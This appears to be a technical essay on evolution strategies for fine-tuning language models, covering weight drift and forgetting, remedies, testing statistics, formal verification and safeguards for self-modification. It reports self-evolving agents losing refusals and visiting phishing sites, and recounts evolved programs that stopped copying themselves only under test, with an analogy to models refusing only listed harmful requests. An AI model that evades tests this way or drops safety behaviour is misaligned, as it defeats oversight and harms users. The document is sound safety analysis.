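The researchers tested for forgetting by training the Qwen model on Countdown and measuring its accuracy on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Under evolution, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to roughly 10% below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 steps, evolution had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had, and the researchers attribute the forgetting to these large changes, which were spread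 over nearly all the weights.

That experiment covers one model, one training task and one earlier ability, and the paper acknowledges that a single test can't capture everything a model may lose. The distance and the loss grew together during one run, but any other effect of long training, such as overfitting to the 200 examples, would have grown too.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* favours the overfitting explanation. In its experiments, training on GSM8K moved the weights of three models 41 to 44 times as far under evolution as under GRPO, yet the evolved models mostly kept their other abilities. GRPO did better with one attempt per question, changing the average score on five other tasks by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 points, compared with +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 under evolution. Evolution did better with 32 attempts, of which only one had to succeed. On that measure, all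 three evolved models improved and all three GRPO models got worse.

Hoy and colleagues' evolved model lost much more of its earlier training with 300 steps per task than with 100, which suggests that the number of steps contributes to the loss. They too used only 200 examples per task, so overfitting may have contributed. But overfitting can't explain why randomly displacing the weights, which involves no training, lowered the MMLU and IFEval scores in a similar way.

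*Preventing Forgetting in LLM Training with Evolution Strategies* describes the losses as drift rather than permanent forgetting, because earlier abilities often recover as training continues. This recovery is compatible with a random walk, since an ability that depends on a few directions can return when the weights happen to move back along them, even though the total distance from the starting weights keeps growing. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning can cause such losses.

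Cognizant (2026), whose laboratory carried out this work, found no significant dependence on model size between 1.5 and 7 billion weights. The total distance grows with the square root of d, but the typical change to each weight, α√(T/N), is the same in large and small models.

### Remedies and what they cost

If the score is a straight slope without noise, each step moves the model a distance of about α in the useful direction, as Dailey and colleagues show. After T steps the useful distance is αT. Dividing the drift by it gives

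drift / useful distance ≈ √(d/(NT))

NT is the total number of tests, so only running more tests or searching fewer dimensions can reduce the drift for a given amount of progress. With four billion weights and 3,000 tests, the ratio is about 1,150. Doubling the population doubles the number of tests and reduces the drift by 29%. Halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps has the same effect and takes the same amount of computation.

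Raising N from 30 to 256 without changing the learning rate would cut the drift to about a third, but each step would need 8.5 times as many tests, which Cognizant considers unrealistic for most teams. Dailey and colleagues found that the improvement per step hardly grew once the population exceeded 30, so the extra tests would do little except reduce the drift. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, 100 steps of evolution already took an estimated 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO.

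Stopping earlier saves computation, but drift grows with the square root of the number of steps, so halving the steps reduces drift by only 29%. If the model is still learning, stopping early also gives up a good part of the progress. In Hoy and colleagues' single-task runs, stopping at 100 steps instead of 300 lowered the score by 8.4 points on chemistry and by 0.9 to 3.5 points on the other tasks. Once the task score has levelled off, stopping sacrifices almost no performance. In the HellaSwag experiment, stopping at 200 steps instead of 500 would have cut drift by over a third with little loss on Countdown.

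Cognizant's researchers propose a third approach, Anchored Weight Decay, which penalises drift by pulling the weights back towards their starting values. If each step removes a fraction p of a weight's displacement, only noise opposes the pull in the flat directions, so the squared distance levels off at about α²d/(2pN) instead of growing without limit. With p = 0.01 and Hoy and colleagues' settings, the distance would level off at about 61. The pull also shrinks the useful changes, so the model will fall somewhat short of the best score on the new task, and the shortfall will grow as p increases.

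Another option is to put the old tasks into the fitness test, though this protects only the abilities that someone thought to include. In *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks*, Pitzalis, Nisioti and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to control three simulated robots in turn. When the networks were no longer tested on earlier robots, they became much worse at controlling them. Adding about a quarter more tests, on robots the network had already learned to control, preserved most of the earlier skills. Adding more tests than that made the network learn to control the new robots less well.

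How much a network forgets also depends on how compatible its tasks are. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution strategies and genetic algorithms with reinforcement learning methods designed for changing tasks, and found the evolutionary methods competitive. A good solution is surrounded by a region in which perturbed networks still solve the task. A method's ability to learn new tasks without losing old ones was related to how much these regions overlapped for consecutive tasks. Rewarding novel behaviour made a genetic algorithm adapt more readily but forget more.

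The most drastic remedy is to search far fewer dimensions. In *Hyper-ES*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first did ten GRPO runs of seven steps each on different parts of the training data. They then used an evolution strategy to choose how to combine the ten resulting weight changes in each part of the model. For a model with half a billion weights, this leaves 960 numbers to search. The result was about 1% better than GRPO alone, with 10% fewer gradient updates. The search can't drift in directions that the gradient runs didn't supply, but the method needs backpropagation, which evolution was supposed to avoid. Gu and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results don't show whether other abilities survived.

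### Safety behaviour over repeated changes

A fitness test that scores arithmetic doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. If a system keeps modifying itself under such a test, nothing selects for refusal, and each round of changes can weaken it a little. The experiments on evolved language models described here measured knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but not refusal.

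The closest evidence comes from systems that trained themselves by gradient descent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined three of them. In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself programming problems and learns from solving them. AgentGen generates planning tasks and trains on them, and SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks related to its recent failures. All three became less safe overall. SEAgent stopped refusing harmful instructions and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

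Shao and colleagues tested the Absolute-Zero model every ten steps over 200 steps of training, and its share of safe responses tended to fall throughout. Safety declined even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Later safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Other systems in the study also lost safety behaviour, although their weights did not change. One coding agent, SE-Agent, kept notes on strategies from earlier tasks. It refused 99.4% of harmful programming requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. With AFlow, which rearranges the steps a model takes to solve a problem, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. This kind of loss therefore does not require a random walk through weight space. Like an evolved network, these systems improved against a measure that did not include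 safety.

Such losses are not inevitable. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, steadily weakened safety-related behaviour, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers kept it close to the original level for most models and measures. Absolute-Zero also learns from automatically checked answers, but the versions that Shao and colleagues tested started from models with no safety training, whose safe behaviour may already have been less stable. If GRPO protects untested behaviour partly by changing the weights so little, evolution strategies lack that protection, but only a direct comparison of refusals could show whether this matters.

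Adding harmful requests to the fitness test would allow selection for refusal, at least for the kinds of request the test includes. A penalty on change covers more kinds of behaviour, but its effect depends on which earlier version the program compares the new one with. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) proposes a penalty for departing from the previous version, which can let small losses accumulate. If a model starts by refusing 99% of harmful requests and loses one percentage point per round, each version is close to the one before, but after 30 rounds the model refuses 69%. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this, but would also penalise the large cumulative changes that repeated self-improvement is meant to produce.

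## What testing and proof can establish about evolved weights

Testers compare a new version of a network with the original by running both on a sample of inputs, which may miss a fault. Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests on inputs of the same kind is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

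A network that passes 3,000 trials without a failure may still fail once in 1,000 uses. At that rate, a system that answers a million requests a day would fail a thousand times a day. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. The results also apply only to the set of weights tested. An evolution strategy changes every weight in every generation, so strictly speaking, the trial count restarts from zero each time.

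The 3/n rule also assumes that nobody chose the network because it passed. Suppose 1,000 networks each fail once in 500 uses, twice the rate that 3,000 clean trials seem to rule out. Each has a 0.25% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, so on average two or three will pass. A program that keeps only networks with clean records will keep those, although they are no safer than the rest.

### Lucky winners and accumulating errors

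Selection inflates average scores in the same way. Suppose 1,000 networks would each solve half of all possible questions, and each is tested on its own 200 questions. Their scores will have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring network will seem to solve about 61% of questions, though it will average 50% on new ones.

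With 20,000 questions per network, the inflation would be only about one point, but the test would take a hundred times as much work. Such and colleagues used a remedy that took less work, giving 30 extra games to only their ten best Atari players. An evolution strategy is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't pick a single winner, but it can still fit its central network to the training questions over many generations.

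Errors also add up over repeated self-modification. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of doing harm that nobody notices, the chance that at least one of 100 changes does such harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a risk of about one in 10,000 per change. To establish a risk that low by the 3/n rule, someone would have to audit about 30,000 accepted changes in depth and find no harm in any of them.

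This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If most harmful changes pass because of one flaw in the test, some systems will accumulate many of them and others none.

### Programs that stopped copying when tested

A test that decides which candidates survive can also fail systematically. Lehman and colleagues include an account from Charles Ofria, who was studying how self-copying computer programs cope with high mutation rates. As in Clune and colleagues' simulations, programs that performed certain tasks copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study tolerance of mutations separately, so he tried to stop the programs from speeding up. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. The system removed the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent and otherwise left it in the population.

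Copying rates were constant at first but later rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test. In the population, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

Selection can produce this without any program having a concept of a test. One plausible route takes two mutations. The first makes a program stop copying when it receives the test inputs. This mutant passes because it is no faster than its parent, and it copies almost as much as its parent in the population if those inputs are rare there. A later mutation makes one of its descendants copy faster, but the test doesn't detect this because the descendant stops copying during the test. The system removes fast programs that lack the first mutation, so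 only those with it survive. If they copy themselves 20% faster than the other programs, their numbers relative to the others grow about 95-fold in 25 generations.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the population. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because the programs now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. The system tested only new mutants, so a program that passed could make exact copies of itself without another test. If 20 such mutants arise, the chance that the test stops all of them is about one in a million.

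Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent. The system removed any program at the point when it would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because the system measured copying rates where the programs actually reproduced.

The same could happen to a safety test for language models. Suppose a program discards every evolved model that answers any request on a fixed list of harmful requests. A model that refuses harmful requests in general will survive, but so will one that refuses only those on the list. If refusing in general lowers the model's score on its main task, selection will favour the narrower behaviour. An audit that doesn't affect which networks survive doesn't create this pressure, but people usually want to act on what an audit finds.

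### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

A proof can cover every possible input, including those no tester thought of. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in 2003, relies on proof instead of tests when it changes itself. Its designers give it axioms, which are formal statements about its hardware, code and environment, and a utility function, which defines what it should achieve.

While one part of the program works on ordinary tasks, another searches systematically for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would give higher expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds one, it makes the switch. The comparison includes the option of waiting for a better change, so if the axioms are true, the machine never makes a switch that it should have postponed. It can also rewrite the part that searches for proofs, but only after finding the same kind of proof. The system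 therefore proposes and judges changes itself, using a standard set by its designers.

Finding the proofs is one practical obstacle. If each step offers ten choices, there are 10³⁰ possible proofs of 30 steps, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years. Yampolskiy classes Gödel machines as a variant of brute-force search through programs, which he calls infeasible in practice. A good theorem prover avoids checking most of these possible proofs, so the obstacle shrinks as theorem provers improve.

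Stating what to prove is harder. In a board game, the rules supply the axioms and winning defines the utility. Nobody has axioms about people and the world that would let us prove one set of weights gives more helpful answers than another. If the axioms are false, a machine that requires proof before changing its weights could still approve a harmful change on the basis of a valid proof. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, there may also be beneficial changes that the machine can never prove beneficial, and it would have to reject them.

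A proof of safety also applies only to the code it describes, so a self-modifying system needs a new proof after every change. Yampolskiy suspects that proving slightly modified code safe would be easier than writing a proof from scratch. He also cites Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, who argue that self-programming systems have to rely on experiments because proofs of correctness are intractable. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on experiments rather than proofs.

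### Proving one property of one network

Proving a single, precisely stated property of a finished network is more practical. For example, the XOR network outputs 1 for the inputs (1, 0), and a user might want proof that the output stays above 0.5 when each input is off by up to 0.1. Tests can't provide that proof, because there are infinitely many such inputs.

A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, works with ranges instead of single numbers. The sum of the two inputs lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so h1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h2 lies between 0 and 0.2. The output is h1 − 2·h2, so it lies between 0.4 and 1.2. The lower limit is below 0.5, so this attempt fails to prove the property even though it is true. The output range is too wide because the calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent, when they actually rise together.

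The verifier can then complete the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If the sum s is at most 1, h2 is 0 and the output equals s, which is at least 0.8. If s is greater than 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which is also at least 0.8.

Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying networks made of such units is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every network could therefore also be used to solve a huge family of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists think no such method is possible.

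Their proof turns logical puzzles into networks. Suppose a puzzle asks whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) for its variables satisfies a list of conditions. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network that adds up these results can reach the total number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution. (Additional units handle inputs between 0 and 1.) A verifier that can always tell whether the output reaches that number can therefore solve every such puzzle.

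This theorem concerns the worst case, and real networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues themselves verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each.

#### What verifiers attempt in 2026

An annual competition shows the range of problems that current verifiers attempt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, which ranked 13 tools. For each problem, a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. Some of the networks were:

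| Network's purpose | Weights | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 allowed to vary |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how difficult a problem is. A lattice network with 67 million weights has only two inputs to vary, while in some of the VGG16 problems every pixel value in a large image can change slightly. A problem's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that the tools can solve it, and a tool that ran out of time on a problem scored nothing for it.

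Transformers are still difficult to verify. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one of the usual components to make verification easier. The models classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For each image, tools had up to 100 seconds to prove that changing each colour value by at most 1/255 could not alter the classification.

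Even a correct proof may not describe the program that runs, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues found that a counterexample very close to a limit could count as valid or invalid depending on such numerical details. The competition therefore ran every proposed counterexample with the same software on the same type of hardware, which makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

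Rounding matters more in evolved systems because selection can exploit the difference between a computer's calculation and the ideal one. The aircraft-braking software in Lehman and colleagues' collection exploited this difference by making a number overflow. A verifier that assumed unlimited real numbers would also be wrong about Sarkar and colleagues' integer language model, which depends on the hardware clipping large numbers.

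For language models, stating the property to be proved is probably a greater problem than the size of the network. "No small change to this image alters its label" is easy to express as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "refuses harmful requests". A comparison between versions is easier to state. The competition's new specification language can refer to several networks at once, so a user could ask whether a modified network's outputs ever differ from the original's by more than a set amount. A proof that they never do would limit how much the change could affect behaviour, without requiring a definition of good behaviour. But the proof would cover only the stated range of inputs, and the modified network could still have the original's faults.

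### Yudkowsky's argument against evolutionary methods

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, Yudkowsky argues that evolutionary methods are unsuited to building safe self-improving AI. Evolved code usually does what its designers asked under the conditions they tested, but "the code may also do something else on the side". That may be tolerable in a finished product, but in a system that keeps redesigning itself, a side effect could change the goals that guide the next redesign. Yudkowsky therefore wants each cycle of self-improvement to preserve the system's goals precisely.

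The essay *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a possible failure in which an AI first modifies itself haphazardly, through changes that are improvements overall but may shift its values. It then becomes capable enough to guarantee that later changes preserve its values, which makes whatever values it has at that point permanent. The essay instead favors a guarantee that would hold through a billion successive modifications.

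If each change carries an independent risk of altering the system's goals, no realistic test could show that the risk is low enough for a very long series of changes. Even if the risk were only one in a billion per change, the chance of at least one such alteration in a billion changes would be 63%. With proof, the changes share the same risk. If there is a 1% chance that the proof checker or the axioms contain a serious error, the total risk stays at about 1%, however many changes the system makes.

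Yudkowsky's model for reliable self-modification is the design of computer chips, which manufacturers can't repair after sale. Engineers guide a theorem prover through the intermediate steps of a proof, and a simple program checks the result. A checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. He suggests that an advanced AI might do the work of both the engineers and the theorem prover when it modifies its own code.

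#### How much of the argument is about evolution

Most of the argument also applies to gradient descent. A network trained by gradients also does what its designers asked most of the time under the conditions they tested. Yudkowsky's chapter criticises neural networks as opaque, whatever method trained them. Nobody can prove that a large language model's goals survive a round of fine-tuning by evolution or by gradient descent, so requiring that goals be preserved exactly rules out both.

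Yudkowsky also points out that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, and that engineers succeed because they choose designs they understand. This is a good argument for designing systems with verification in mind, but evolved networks can still be verifiable in principle. A network that processes a fixed number of inputs in a fixed number of steps is much simpler than an arbitrary program, and for many such networks a verifier can prove or disprove any precisely stated property, given enough time.

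In an ordinary evolutionary run, the fitness function is in a separate program and stays the same when the network changes. Yudkowsky's concern becomes serious when the system's own weights help judge changes or set the standard for judging them, because an error can then affect which later changes survive.

Interpretability methods, which try to work out from a network's weights and hidden states how it reaches its outputs, apply to both kinds of training. Astra compares hidden states and Fan and colleagues' model compares weight sizes, and neither comparison depends on how the weights were produced. Interpretability could catch some faults that tests miss, but it doesn't yet fully explain a large network trained either way.

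### What evolution adds to the difficulty

An evolved change is harder to inspect because nearly all of the movement in the weights is random. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones therefore gives something close to a list of random numbers. Untested abilities also drift, so a reviewer has more unrelated behaviour to check.

An evolutionary update also changes the whole network, so a verifier has to recalculate the ranges for every layer. If an editor changes only one late layer, the verifier can reuse the ranges it has already calculated for earlier layers, because those layers still compute the same things. Ordinary fine-tuning by gradient descent also requires a full recalculation, so small, deliberate edits like Astra's have this advantage over both methods.

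An evolutionary update is also harder to explain than a gradient update. With gradients, a program can calculate how each training example affected each weight. An evolution strategy normally records only a total score for each perturbed network. If that total is an average over questions, a program that saves the score for each question can split the update into one contribution per question, but with only 30 perturbations, each contribution would be very noisy.

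Evolution has the advantage for auditing that a run can be recorded compactly. In Qiu and colleagues' method, 30 seeds and 30 scores specify each update completely, so at four bytes per number, the record of a 500-generation run takes up 120,000 bytes. A single copy of a model with four billion weights takes up about eight billion bytes at two bytes per weight. An auditor who has the starting model and the record of the run can reconstruct every intermediate version and test it for faults that nobody was looking for during the run.

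### Safeguards for accepting a change

Without proofs, a developer must decide from limited evidence whether to accept each change. Wu, Xu and colleagues count independent validation among the central constraints on recursive self-improvement. For the same reason, the tests, records and acceptance rule should stay out of the system's reach.

#### Reserved tests

Problems that played no part in the search give an unbiased estimate of a network's accuracy on problems of that kind, but only once. If a developer tests ten equally good networks on the same 200 reserved problems and picks the best, its score will overstate its accuracy by about five percentage points on average. Fan and colleagues tested each session's edit only once on reserved problems. A system that makes many changes needs a steady supply of new problems. Testing a hundred changes on 3,000 new problems each would take 300,000.

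Reserved problems can also share a flaw with the training problems. Yudkowsky tells a story, which he warns may be apocryphal, about a network trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It classified all the reserved photographs correctly and then failed on new ones. The photographs with tanks, including the reserved ones, were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. To catch this kind of mistake, the developer needs test cases from a different source.

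#### Paired comparisons

Running the old and new versions on the same problems makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that on 1,000 problems, a change fixes 60 wrong answers and breaks 40 right ones, for a gain of two percentage points. Fan and colleagues estimate the standard error as

√( Σ(dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) )

where dᵢ is the difference on problem i, δ is the average difference and m is the number of problems. Here the standard error is 1.0 point, so the gain is twice its standard error. If each version had answered its own 1,000 problems with about half of them right, the standard error would have been 2.2 points, larger than the gain itself.

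The average score doesn't show which answers got worse, and forty new answers to dangerous requests would be unacceptable even where forty new arithmetic mistakes might be acceptable. Fan and colleagues also reported how many answers improved and how many got worse, and a careful developer would read the ones that got worse. A paired comparison can't detect a fault that both versions share. It should include the original as well as the previous version, so that small losses don't accumulate unnoticed.

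#### Stored lineages and rollback

The default should be to leave the system unchanged, as in the sessions where Fan and colleagues' model withdrew its edit. An evolutionary program can likewise keep the last accepted network until a new one passes every check, and store all earlier ones.

If a fault appears later, the developer can use stored versions to find the change that introduced it. Suppose the fault came from one of 100 accepted changes and has been present ever since. The developer can test the version halfway through, discard the half of the history that can't contain the change, and repeat. About seven tests are enough. The search doesn't work well for a gradual decline, and it needs a test that reliably detects the fault. Ofria's first test, for example, would have shown no speed-up at any point in the lineage.

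Seeds save storage, but they may not reproduce the weights exactly, because rounding can differ between machines and software versions. Subtracting an update from the current weights can also leave small rounding errors. Saving occasional full copies of the weights solves both problems. Rollback discards every useful change made after the fault, unless the developer can reapply those changes without the fault. It restores only the weights, so it can't undo anything the system did while the fault went unnoticed.
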